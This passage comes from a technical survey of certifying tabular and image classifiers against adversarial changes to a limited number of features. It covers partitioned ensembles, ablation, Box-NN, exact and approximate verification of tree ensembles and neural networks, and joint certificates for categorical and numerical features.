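| Weather | Partition, linear submodels | T = 15 | 76.2% | 3 |
| Weather | Ablation, linear model | m = 45 | 75.2% | 1 |
| Ames | Partition, boosted trees | T = 21 | 65.5% | 3 |
| Ames | Partition, linear submodels | T = 15 | 66.6% | 2 |
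| Ames | Ablation, linear model | m = 60 | 67.2% | 1 |

The headline results, 4 against 1 and 3 against 1, compare boosted trees with linear models. When both methods use linear models, the lead shrinks by one feature in each task, to 3 against 1 on Weather and 2 against 1 on Ames. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that ablated training generally rules out boosted trees. Treating hidden features as missing values might make boosted trees usable, but the experiments don't test this.

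Certifying one prediction took about 0.0001 seconds on Weather and 0.00035 seconds on Ames. Ablation, which evaluated 100,000 copies of each row, took 0.31 seconds on Weather and 0.38 on Ames. Training was also 18 times faster on Weather with 31 submodels and 60 times faster on Ames with 51.

The cost in accuracy was considerable. A single boosted-tree model was correct on 92.7% of the Weather rows and 88.1% of the Ames rows. Five submodels gave 85.3% on Weather with a median of 2, and 84.6% on Ames with a median of 1. Certified accuracy on Weather shows how the choice of T shifts the balance:

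| Submodels, T | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 7 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.6% | 39.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 | 76.1% | 70.8% | 64.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 0.9% |
| 31 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 58.2% | 48.8% | 32.8% | 15.8% |
| 45 | 58.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 35.1% | 22.9% |
| Same temperature for every row | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

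The last row shows a model that ignores its input and always predicts the median temperature of the training data. For certificates covering ten changed features, even the ensemble with 45 submodels beats this model by only one percentage point, so a certificate that large has little value here.

The median on Weather also only just reaches 4, since 50.01% of the test rows are certified for four or more features. Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned the columns to submodels at random. With 11 submodels, the share of rows certified for four features had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across ten random splits. A different split into 21 groups could easily have given a median of 3.

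### Where the lead over ablation comes from

Ablation has a slight advantage in the share of votes that changed features can affect. Suppose both methods give each classifier two of the 14 columns in the Adult data. Two changed features can affect two of the seven submodels, or 28.6% of the votes. In ablation they affect 27.5% of the copies, because a few copies include both changed features. For the same share of correct votes, ablation therefore certifies at least as much.

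The submodel ensemble's lead over ablation must come from better votes. Each submodel always gets the same columns, so its weights can be fitted to them, while ablation's base classifier needs one set of weights that works for every subset. On Weather, an ensemble of linear submodels with about 12 columns each was right on 79.6% of the rows, compared with 57.7% for ablation with a linear model and 12 visible columns. Sampling also sets ablation back slightly.

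The accuracy gap between ablation and partitioning is smaller on images, and ablation can be the more accurate of the two. With about 50 visible pixels, ablation classified 97.1% of handwritten digits correctly, with a median guarantee of 8 changed pixels. A partition into 15 groups classified 96.8% correctly, with a median guarantee of 7. Convolutional networks lose less accuracy than a linear model when inputs are missing at random.

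### Columns, attributes and overlapping groups

The radii of 4 and 3 are numbers of columns, and the random split can put related columns in different submodels. The earlier caution about the house-price columns therefore applies to Weather too. If each fact appears in two columns, and those columns are in different submodels, a certificate for four columns covers only two false facts.

Designers can also let the groups of columns overlap, so that each submodel sees as many columns as before but each column goes to several submodels. Computing the exact radius is then NP-hard in general, because it requires solving a covering problem to find the r features that reach the most submodels. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use a lower bound on the radius that is fast to compute. On the Weather dataset, with groups the size of those in an 11-way split, overlap raised certified accuracy from 78.9% to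 80.7% for one changed feature but lowered it from 19.4% to 17.5% for five. It also made the results depend less on the random split.

### An earlier forest

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues had already built forests on this principle for two-class problems in *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (2021). They first choose the number of changed features, r, that the forest should withstand. They then split the columns at random into 2r + 1 groups and train one tree on each, so changing r features can affect at most r trees, and the majority stay unchanged. They repeat this with new random splits and pool all the trees.

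Calzavara and colleagues point out that the ensemble can still be wrong when an attack leaves most of its trees untouched, because some of those trees may be wrong already. Suppose r = 2 and four of five trees classify a row correctly. If the attacker flips two of those four, only two correct votes remain and the prediction changes. With a single split of the features into 2r + 1 groups, certifying r features therefore requires a unanimous vote.

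Pooling several splits makes the groups overlap, so the vote gap no longer gives the radius directly. The forest's certificate instead depends on the path a row takes through each tree. If the path never tests a feature, changing that feature cannot alter the tree's answer. For each feature, the method counts the correct trees whose paths test it. It counts upward and downward changes separately, since an attacker cannot raise and lower the same value at once.

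For example, a forest might have nine trees that all classify a row correctly. Marital status is on the row's path in three trees, occupation in two and capital gain in two. A quick bound adds the two largest counts, so two changed features might affect 3 + 2 = 5 trees, and the row is not certified. A slower bound counts each tree only once, even if both changed features are on its path. If one tree tests both marital status and occupation, and another tests both marital status and capital gain, no two features affect more than four trees. At least five correct votes remain, so the row is certified for two changed features.

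In a preprint with the same title, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of forest on small tables. An ordinary random forest can use any feature in any tree. The random-subset forest gives each tree a random 20% of the features, so many trees may still use the same feature. They built the partitioned forest shown here to withstand changes to five features.

| Data | Columns | Ordinary forest: accuracy at r = 0, 1, 2 | Random subsets: accuracy at r = 0, 1, 2 | Partitioned forest: accuracy at r = 0, 1, 2 |
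|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 96%, 91%, 80% | 96%, 92%, 87% | 95%, 93%, 90% |
| Spam email | 57 | 96%, 58%, 18% | 90%, 82%, 70% | 86%, 83%, 77% |
| Wine | 13 | 98%, 87%, 15% | 97%, 92%, 71% | 95%, 92%, 79% |

These figures are the true accuracy under the worst attack, which a program can find by trying one value from every interval between a feature's thresholds. The ordinary spam filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 18% when an attacker could change two of the 57 features. The partitioned forest kept 77% under the same attack, but without an attack it was ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary filter. The Wine data have only 178 rows, a third of which served as the test set, so a difference of a few points there amounts to one or two test rows.

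The bounds were close to the true accuracy when the forest had enough groups. On the breast cancer data with two changed features, a forest built to withstand three changes had a true accuracy of 90.0%, and the slower bound certified 88.1%. For a forest built to withstand only one change, the true accuracy was 67.0%, but both bounds certified 0%. This forest has three groups per split. Two changed features can affect two of those groups, and the bounds count this as losing two of three votes.

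Hammoudeh and Lowd object that this approach needs a separate model for each target radius and that exact certification is NP-complete in the worst case. The first objection applies only to the guarantee built into the forest's design, because the bounds work for any number of changed features on the same forest. Calzavara and colleagues report them for more than 20 changed pixels on pairs of handwritten digits. For a single split of the features, half the vote gap is a much simpler bound, and it applies to submodels of any kind.

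### The nearest box

A model can also resist changed features without an ensemble. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) proposed Box-NN, a classifier that stores a set of labelled boxes, each with an interval for every feature. The distance from a row to a box is the number of the row's features that fall outside the box's intervals, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

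The original method uses numbers, but the count works equally well if a box lists allowed categories. With one hypothetical box per class and six features, the man in the Adult data compares with the boxes like this:

| Feature | His value | Box for $50,000 or less | Box for above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 39 | 17 to 50: inside | 35 to 65: inside |
| Education code | 13 | 1 to 13: inside | 14 to 16: outside |
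| Capital gain | $2,174 | $0 to $5,000: inside | $7,000 to $99,999: outside |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 10 to 45: inside | 46 to 80: outside |
| Marital status | never married | never married or divorced: inside | married: outside |
| Occupation | clerical | clerical, sales or service: inside | managerial or professional: outside |
| Distance | | 0 | 5 |

Changing one feature changes the distance to any box by at most 1. After two changes, he is at most 2 away from the first box and at least 3 away from the second, so the prediction stays the same. In general, if the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with a different label is at distance d₂, the certificate covers any number of changed features r below (d₂ − d₁)/2. Computing it requires comparing the row with each box once, without sampling or voting.

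Real data need many boxes per class, and the boxes have to be learned. Pal and colleagues start with small boxes around random training examples and adjust their edges by gradient descent to enlarge the certificates. Gradient descent can't use the number of features outside their intervals, because that number changes in whole steps. During training, they instead use how far each value lies outside its interval.

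On handwritten digits, Box-NN reached a median certificate of 13 pixels, compared with 12 for feature partition aggregation with a run-off and 10 for the improved version of ablation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, its median was 22, compared with 16 for the original version of ablation, the only other method in that test. Other methods certified more images against changes to only a few pixels.

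The one-pixel lead on digits is uncertain because the paper's theorem and its formula for certified accuracy don't match. The theorem requires r to be strictly less than half the difference in distances, but the formula also counts r equal to half that difference, where two labels can tie. If the experiments follow the formula, some radii may be too large by one, which could erase the lead.

Box-NN depends on how far apart the classes are. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class has a region that contains all but a fraction δ of its rows, and at most a fraction γ of its rows lie within 2r changed features of another class's region. The classifier's error is then at most δ + γ against any r changed features. For r = 2, for example, typical rows of one class must differ from every point in another class's region in at least five features. In the Adult data, many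 people on opposite sides of the $50,000 line agree in most columns, so this separation probably fails for a large part of the table even at small r.

They also prove a converse for features that run from 0 to 1. If a classifier has an error of at most δ against r changed features, then at least one class must have at least a 1 − δ share of its rows in a region of volume at most C·exp(−r²/d), where C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the classifier. This requirement is weak when r is small. With 14 numerical columns (d = 14) and r = 3, the exponential is 0.53, so the region may still fill more than half of the space of possible rows.

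Pal and colleagues tested only images, and they say the main limitation is that good boxes are hard to learn, particularly on more complicated data. Tables with categorical features would add another difficulty, because the training method measures how far a value lies outside its interval. That distance makes sense for age or capital gain but not for occupation. Such tables would need a different way to learn the boxes, though the certificate would apply unchanged.

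## Can an existing tree ensemble or neural network be verified directly?

Ablation, partitioned ensembles and Box-NN produce certificates by replacing the model with one that limits each feature's influence. A lender may instead want to keep its existing boosted-tree model and find out how robust it is. Direct verification computes whether any allowed change to a row could alter the model's prediction. The model stays the same, so it loses no accuracy but becomes no more robust. The difficulty of the computation depends on the type of model and on how the threat model measures a change.

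### Exact count radii for decision stumps

The simplest case is an ensemble of decision stumps. Here are four hypothetical stumps on three features of the Adult data, for a model that predicts an income above $50,000 if the sum is positive:

| Split | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gain above $5,000? | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Capital gain above $20,000? | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Married? | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Weekly hours above 45? | +0.1 | −0.4 |

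Two of the stumps test capital gain. Adding their outputs gives a single step function, which is −0.5 up to $5,000, +0.5 from there to $20,000, and +0.1 above $20,000. Each feature then has one current contribution and one highest possible contribution. For the man in the first row, who has a gain of $2,174, has never married and works 40 hours a week, they are:

| Feature | Now | Highest possible | Largest rise |
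|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Marital status | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weekly hours | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

His score is −1.5. One false answer raises it to −0.5 at most, so the prediction stays the same. Two false answers can raise it by 1.0 + 0.8, to +0.3, which flips the prediction, so his count radius is exactly 1.

An auditor who tried only the lowest and highest value of each column would wrongly conclude that the row withstands two changes. A capital gain of $99,999 adds only 0.6 to the score, so combining it with a false claim of marriage gives −0.1. The most damaging gain lies between $5,000 and $20,000.

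Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, proved that this method is exact for any stump ensemble. Let gⱼ(v) be the merged output of the stumps on feature j when its value is v, and let F(x) be the model's score. For a row with the answer "no", the largest rise from feature j is

cⱼ = max over v of gⱼ(v) − gⱼ(xⱼ).

The prediction withstands any r changes if and only if F(x) plus the sum of the r largest values of cⱼ is not positive. For a row with the answer "yes", the same calculation uses the largest drops. It takes O(T + d log d) time for T stumps and d features, mostly to read the stumps and sort the features.

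The rule resembles the one for the lender's linear score, but it works even if a column has no upper or lower limit. It is exact because the features don't interact. For example, falsely claiming to be married adds 0.8 no matter how the attacker changes capital gain.

Wang and colleagues ran this check on models with 20 stumps each. They had trained the models to withstand small shifts in every feature at once, using a method designed for the L∞ norm.

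| Data | Certified accuracy at r = 1 | Average number of changes withstood | Time per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.4% | 0.04 | 0.0006 s |
| Diabetes | 0% | 0 | 0.0005 s |
| Digits, 1 or 5 | 95.5% | 3.33 | 0.010 s |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 73.6% | 1.22 | 0.012 s |
| Two kinds of shoe | 83.7% | 2.09 | 0.010 s |

On the breast cancer and diabetes tables, changing one feature could flip almost every correct prediction. The check is exact, so the low figures reflect real weaknesses in the models. The same models had certified accuracies of 89% and 65% at the L1 radii in the experiment, so training against small shifts gave almost no protection against one large change. In a table with few columns, 20 stumps are likely to give one column enough influence to decide the prediction.

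### Why the L2 norm is harder

L∞ robustness is also easy to verify for stumps. Each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others, so a verifier finds the worst value of each feature within its interval and adds up the effects. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) used this to compute exact L∞ robustness in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*.

With the L2 norm, the features share one budget and use it up at different rates. Suppose a row needs these changes to reach the nearest useful threshold in each of three features, and reaching a threshold is enough to cross it:

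| Feature | Distance to threshold | Squared distance | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in years | 3 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Weekly hours | 4 | 16 | 0.70 |
| Capital gain, in thousands of dollars | 4.1 | 16.81 | 0.90 |

An L2 radius of 5 allows squared distances that total at most 25. Capital gain offers the largest rise of any single feature, 0.90, and also the largest per unit of budget. But it uses 16.81 of that budget, and the remaining 8.19 isn't enough to change either of the other two features. Changing age and weekly hours together uses exactly 25 and raises the score by 1.15. A verifier that picked the most damaging feature first would miss this larger rise and could wrongly certify the row.

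This is the knapsack problem of packing a bag of limited capacity with items of different weights and values. Wang and colleagues proved that any knapsack problem can be written as a stump ensemble. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature, with the item's value as the stump's effect and the item's weight raised to the power 1/p as the distance to the threshold. Exact verification is therefore NP-complete for L1, L2 and every other norm with finite p above 0, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

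When the attacker can change r features, every item weighs 1, so the attacker's best choice is the r most valuable items. In the example, changing two features raises the score by at most 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60. Under an L∞ limit of 5, the attacker can make all three changes, which raises the score by 2.05.

The results for the three kinds of tree model are:

| Model | L∞ | Number of changed features | L1 or L2 |
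|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Ensemble of stumps | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single tree is easy to verify under every distance measure because each leaf, or end point, covers a box of possible rows. The verifier measures the distance from the row to every leaf that gives a different answer from the row's own. For a feature count, this distance is the number of the row's features that fall outside the leaf's box, as in Box-NN, and the radius is one less than the smallest distance.

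These results concern the hardest possible cases. For the 20-stump models, an exact solver needed at most about 0.11 seconds per row for the L1 norm. Wang and colleagues wrote a faster program that approximates the answer by dividing the budget into small steps. It rounds in the attacker's favour, so its certificates remain sound. It ran 40 to 120 times faster than the exact solver, and its certified accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact solver's.

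### Deeper trees

Adding up the effects of changing each feature separately no longer works when a tree tests two features in a row. Suppose a tree outputs +1 if a person is married and has a capital gain above $5,000, and −1 otherwise. For an unmarried person with no gain, changing either feature alone has no effect, but changing both can raise the output by 2.

Features can also interact across trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) shows how hard this can make verification by rewriting 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, as a tree ensemble. The goal in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Each condition becomes a tree with three splits. The leaf for rows that break the condition outputs minus the number of trees, and every other leaf outputs +1. The total is positive only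 if the row satisfies every condition, so finding a row with a positive score means solving the puzzle. The proof doesn't use distance, so the problem is hard whichever distance measure an analyst chooses.

However, the proof allows any number of features to change, and the problem is much easier for small r. Kantchelian and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the most damaging change to a single feature. It goes down each tree once, keeps only the leaves that a row can reach with at most one changed feature, and adds up the effects of each possible value across the trees. They use this as one step of an attack, but because the search covers every possible change to one feature, it also determines exactly whether the prediction withstands r = 1. Its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the model, even with thousands of trees.

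For r = 2 or 3, a program can try one value from every interval between a feature's thresholds, as Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues did for their small forests. If a boosted model splits each of 14 columns at 71 thresholds, giving 72 intervals each, changing two features produces at most 91 × 72², or about 470,000, altered rows. Checking them takes half a second at a million rows per second. At the same speed, checking three changed features takes just over two minutes, but checking five would take about 45 days.

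### Searching with a mixed-integer solver

For larger r, Kantchelian and colleagues translate the whole ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can then search for the smallest successful attack without trying every row. The translation has four parts:

1. A 0/1 variable for each threshold records whether the altered value is below it. If the trees split capital gain at $5,000 and $20,000, these variables are p₁ and p₂. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ ensures that a gain below $5,000 is also below $20,000.
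2. A variable for each leaf records whether the altered row ends there. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must agree with the threshold variables along its path.
3. The outputs of the active leaves must add up to a score on the other side of zero.
4. The solver minimizes the number of changed features. For the man in the Adult data, capital gain contributes 1 − p₁, which is 0 while his gain stays below $5,000 and 1 once it reaches $5,000.

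If the smallest attack changes three features, the count radius is 2. The program handles the L1, L2 and L∞ norms with the same variables by changing how it measures distance.

It can also handle one-hot columns correctly. An extra constraint keeps exactly one occupation column at 1, which rules out a person with two occupations. Kantchelian and colleagues also allow changes to different features to have different weights. If a change to each one-hot column has a weight of one half, a change of occupation alters two columns and counts as 1, so the solver counts original attributes rather than encoded columns.

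They tested the method on handwritten 2s and 6s, with 784 pixels per image. The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4 and misclassified 0.25% of the test images, while a random forest with 80 trees misclassified 0.20%. On 100 images that all the models classified correctly, these two tree ensembles were the least robust by every measure, including the number of changed pixels. Linear classifiers were more robust even though they misclassified 1.5% of the test images.

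They then trained a boosted model against changes to up to 28 pixels. Each of the 1,000 training rounds added a newly altered copy of every training image. The new model misclassified 0.20% of the test images, and attacks had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model in the comparison. But it could be fooled by much smaller L1, L2 and L∞ changes than the original boosted model could. Wang's stumps had the opposite weakness, because training against many small shifts had left them vulnerable to one large change.

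The hardened model's gain in count robustness is less certain than the original model's weakness. The solver found the smallest attack on every image for the original model, but it had not finished on the hardened model after a day on a six-core computer. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore reported the best attack found within an hour, and a smaller one may exist.

### Faster bounds for large ensembles

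An analyst can save time by accepting an incomplete verifier. The crudest one adds up the worst output each tree could give within the allowed changes. The total may be too pessimistic because different trees may need different changes. For example, one tree may reach its worst leaf if marital status changes and another if occupation changes. At r = 1, the sum counts both leaves even though no single altered row can reach both.

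Wang and colleagues reduce this error by grouping the trees, for instance in threes. Within each group, they consider only combinations of leaves that one altered row can reach. The leaves' boxes must overlap, and at most r of the row's features can lie outside the overlap. They then add the worst result from each group, and can merge groups to tighten the bound further. The method works for feature counts as well as norms, although their published tests on deeper trees used the L1 norm. With 20 trees, grouping matched the exact solver's certified accuracy on four of five datasets and was 0.2 percentage points lower on the fifth. It took about 0.012 seconds per row.

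### Ensembles built for fast verification

Another way to avoid the hardness result is to train a model that excludes the hard cases. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) do this in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* by keeping apart the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature.

They give an example with three trees that split one feature at 10, 12 and 17. The row's value is 11, an attacker can move it by up to ε = 2, and all three trees classify the row correctly. Lowering the value to 9 makes the first tree wrong, and raising it to 13 makes the second wrong. No value does both, so the majority vote is safe, but a verifier that examined the trees separately would count two lost votes. If thresholds for the same feature in different trees are always more than 2ε apart, changing a feature can affect at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never interfere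 with each other.

This rule makes verification simple. The program finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts the trees by attack size, and combines the attacks, smallest first, until they change the majority vote. The prediction is robust if and only if the combined attack exceeds the attacker's budget. For an ensemble with T trees and N nodes in total, this takes O(N + T log T) time.

With 101 trees of depth 6, this program verified all 4,200 digit images in the test set in 129 seconds. SILVA, an existing exact verifier for L∞ changes, took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size. SILVA could not decide 168 images within two minutes each, and 166 remained undecided after ten minutes each.

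The restriction had little effect on accuracy for digits, where both models classified 99% of the images correctly. On a malware dataset with 630 features, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 88% at the largest L∞ radius in the experiment, but raised certified accuracy from 78% to 88%. Part of that gain came from a shift toward categorical and ordinal features, whose values are too far apart for a small norm-limited change to turn one into another. An attacker who can set any feature to any value could change them easily, so the gain may not carry over to guarantees on the number of changed features.

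The rule is much stricter when the limit is on the number of changed features. An attacker who can change a feature by any amount can cross every threshold on it, however far apart they are. Preventing attacks from interfering therefore requires that no two trees share a feature, as in feature partition aggregation.

The verification method still improves on half the vote gap, because it uses the number of features that must change to flip each tree. In the earlier vote of six to one, half the vote gap certified two changed features. But if the three submodels that are easiest to flip are trees that require one, two and two changed features, the smallest attack changes five features, and the true radius is 4.

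Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, extend the method to models that add up scores. A tree may now offer the attacker several options, such as a small effect for one changed feature and a larger effect for two:

| Tree | Rise for one changed feature | Rise for two changed features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

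Changing one feature can raise the score by at most 0.5, through tree 2. Changing two features can raise it by at most 1.0, with both changes affecting tree 1. With three changes, the attacker can combine these attacks and raise the score by 1.5. If the score is 1.2 below the threshold, the radius is therefore 2. The program goes through the trees one at a time and records the largest possible rise for each number of changes up to r. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and r.

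Such ensembles can have only a few trees when the table has few columns. If every tree tests three features that no other tree may use, a table with 14 columns supports only four trees. Ordinary boosted models use the same predictive columns many times, so this restriction would probably reduce accuracy much more on the Adult data than it does on images with hundreds of pixels.

### Neural networks and groups of features

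A neural network has no thresholds to list, so a verifier has to examine ranges of values. Exact verification is NP-complete for the common networks built from piecewise-linear units. Linear bounds are faster, but they are often too loose when any r features may change. Checking each group of r features separately avoids that problem, but the number of groups grows quickly:

| Changed features, r | 14 columns | 100 columns | 784 pixels |
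|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 100 | 784 |
| 2 | 91 | 4,950 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 364 | 161,700 | 80 million |
| 4 | 1,001 | 3.9 million | 16 billion |
| 5 | 2,002 | 75 million | 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | 3,003 | 1.2 billion | 320 trillion |

Checking larger groups reduces this work if the groups form a covering design, meaning that every set of r features lies within at least one group. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* illustrates this with the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Every pair of points lies on a line, so seven checks of three features each cover all 21 pairs among seven features.

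Calzone, an earlier verifier from the same research group, applies the idea to images. It first runs a fast incomplete verifier on 400 random pixel groups of each size up to 99, to measure how often that verifier succeeds and how long it takes. It then chooses the group size that should minimize the total time. If the fast verifier can't prove robustness for a group, Calzone covers that group with smaller ones. If the fast verifier still fails on a group of r pixels, Calzone uses an exact mixed-integer solver. The procedure is sound and complete, but at r = 5 it often reached the five-hour time limit.

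Its successor, CoVerD, uses groups of different sizes, which cover the same sets of pixels with fewer checks. On average it verified robust images up to 2.8 times faster than Calzone at r = 4 and up to 5.1 times faster at r = 5, and it verified some images at r = 6 within 42 minutes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then tightened the fast verifier by allowing only r pixels within each large group to change, which made CoVerD another 3.2 times faster on average.

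Deng and colleagues add a way to split the problem one pixel at a time instead of starting with large groups. Their program first computes a bound for all changes to at most r pixels. If this fails, it takes each pixel in turn, lets it vary freely, and allows at most r − 1 changes elsewhere. If a case still fails, the program splits it on another pixel, continuing until r pixels have been selected, and then uses an exact solver. It samples some cases to choose between starting this way and starting with a covering design. In a test on one network at r = 5, the combination verified 61 of 70 images, compared with 49 without covering designs and 56 without splitting on single pixels.

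The next table shows the share of images that the program verified and the average time per verified image. The images are correctly classified digits with no known attack of the given size. The program ran on a server with four high-end graphics processors, with a limit of half an hour per image.

| Network | Neurons | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained against few-pixel attacks | 384 | 100%, under 0.1 s | 100%, 0.5 s | 96%, 5 s | 80%, 54 s |
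| Fully connected, trained against few-pixel attacks | 1,000 | 100%, 0.9 s | 100%, 30 s | 87%, 188 s | 48%, 375 s |
| The same 1,000-neuron network before that training | 1,000 | 100%, 5 s | 99%, 82 s | 69%, 192 s | 22%, 401 s |
| Convolutional | 3,604 | 100%, 9 s | 100%, 20 s | 100%, 49 s | 89%, 131 s |

Training against few-pixel attacks thus also made the 1,000-neuron network easier to verify. Network size also affects how hard verification is. On a convolutional network with 34,688 neurons, the program verified eight of nine images at r = 3, taking an average of 13 minutes for each.

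### Networks on tables with 14 or 100 columns

Deng et al. and the CoVerD paper tested only image classifiers, but we can use the counts above to estimate running times for tables. With 14 columns, there are at most 3,432 groups of any one size. If each check takes 0.01 seconds, a verifier can examine every group in about half a minute, without a covering design. With 100 columns, it would need 27 minutes per row at r = 3 and almost nine days at r = 5, though it could run the checks in parallel.

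Covering designs could reduce the number of checks further. Assigning two columns to each point of the Fano plane gives seven groups of six columns, which cover all 91 pairs in a 14-column table. But each check must prove that the prediction stays the same when six of the 14 columns take any values. Few useful models are likely to pass, so the verifier would have to split most of the groups again. By contrast, Calzone's largest groups contain 99 of 784 pixels, or about 13% of the image, and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Covering designs are therefore more promising for a table with 100 columns, particularly if many of the columns carry similar information.

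Categorical features make some checks easier. In the Adult data, for example, occupation and marital status have only 14 × 7 = 98 possible combinations, so a verifier can run the network on all of them and get an exact answer. The one-hot columns of an attribute again have to change together. Letting each column range freely between 0 and 1 would include impossible inputs, such as a person who is half clerk and half manager, and could make a robust prediction look fragile.

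Numerical features are harder because a network can respond differently to every value. A changed capital gain may lie anywhere from $0 to $99,999, and a linear bound over this whole range may be too loose. If a group has only one or two numerical features, the verifier can divide the range into short intervals and bound the network's output on each. If a column has no limit, the model's builder needs to clip its values first.

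## How can numerical and categorical features be certified together?

A loan applicant who lies about his occupation can also shade his age and working hours on the same form. A joint certificate covers such combinations. It splits a row into a categorical part c and a numerical part v, and guarantees the same prediction for every row (c′, v′) that meets two conditions at once:

- c′ differs from c in at most r features, where r counts only categorical features;
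- ‖v′ − v‖₂ ≤ ε.

Suppose each numerical feature is measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of age is 14 years. With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, the man in the Adult data can have any other occupation while his age changes by seven years, or while smaller changes are spread over all six numerical features.

A norm-ball certificate on the numerical features doesn't cover the new occupation, and a feature-count certificate on all 14 columns would need a radius of 7 to cover one new category and six slightly altered numbers. The joint certificate doesn't cover an invented capital gain of $99,999, because that value is far outside the norm ball.

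### Why two separate certificates don't add up

Suppose a model's score for a row is 1.0 above the threshold. The worst change to one categorical feature lowers it by 0.6, and so does the worst numerical change of norm ε. Each change alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the row is certified separately for r = 1 and for ε. An attacker who makes both changes lowers the score by 1.2, which flips the prediction.

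One certificate covers rows in which only categorical features have changed, and the other covers rows in which only numerical features have changed. Neither covers rows in which both have changed.

If the score is a sum of separate effects, the analyst can certify numerical and categorical features together by adding the worst-case score losses from each type and comparing the total with the margin. This method fails with deeper trees, because a tree that tests a category and then a number may change its output only when both change.

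### Exact smoothing for decision stumps

Horváth and colleagues produced the first joint certificates for tabular data by combining Gaussian smoothing of the numerical features with a worst-case sum over the categorical ones. Their method, derandomized smoothing, works on ensembles of decision stumps. It computes the smoothed model's vote share exactly, so it needs no random copies of the input.

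Take a hypothetical model with two numerical and two categorical features, which predicts an income above $50,000 if its score is positive. The man in the Adult data is 39 and works 40 hours a week, and his score is −1.0. Two numerical stumps can raise it:

- an age above 42.5 adds 0.4;
- a working week above 46 hours adds 0.7.

The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 in standardized units. If one standard deviation is 14 years for age and 12 hours for work, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 years for age and 3 hours for work. The age threshold is then one noise standard deviation away and the hours threshold is two, so a noisy copy crosses them with probabilities of 15.9% and 2.3%. Since the noise on the two features is independent, multiplying the probabilities gives the exact distribution of the score.

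The categorical features get no noise. A false marital status can raise the score by at most 0.5 and a false occupation by at most 0.3, and such a change shifts every possible score by the same amount:

| Thresholds crossed by the noise | Probability | Score, r = 0 | Score, r = 1 | Score, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.2% | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Age only | 15.5% | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
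| Hours only | 1.9% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Both | 0.4% | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Share of "no" answers, p | | 99.6% | 97.7% | 82.2% |
| Certified L2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(p) | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

This is sound because the attacker's changes can be treated in sequence, with the categories first. After any one category change, the model still returns "no" for at least 97.7% of the copies. The standard Gaussian guarantee then applies to the row with the new category and covers any numerical shift shorter than 0.50. The prediction for the man is therefore certified against one false category combined with a numerical shift shorter than 0.50.

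The categorical part of this calculation is exact for the ensemble, but the numerical part can be loose because the Gaussian formula does not use the structure of the stumps. When no category changes, the formula gives a radius of 0.67, while the smoothed stumps in this example withstand any shift up to about 0.74.

Real models have more features and more thresholds, and listing every combination soon becomes impossible. Six features with ten levels each already give a million. Horváth and colleagues avoid this with dynamic programming, which builds up the distribution one feature at a time:

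1. Merge all stumps on the same feature into one step function, and use the normal distribution to find the probability of each step.
2. Round the stump outputs to a grid, typically of 100 steps between 0 and 1, so that the total can take only a limited number of values.
3. Start with a total of zero, which has probability 1.
4. For each feature in turn, add each of its possible outputs to each total so far, multiply the probabilities, and merge equal totals.

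With six stumps there are at most 601 totals to track. The rounding is part of the model, so the result is exact for the model in use. With more than 500 stumps, the program certified about 2,000 images of handwritten 2s and 6s in 1.2 seconds.

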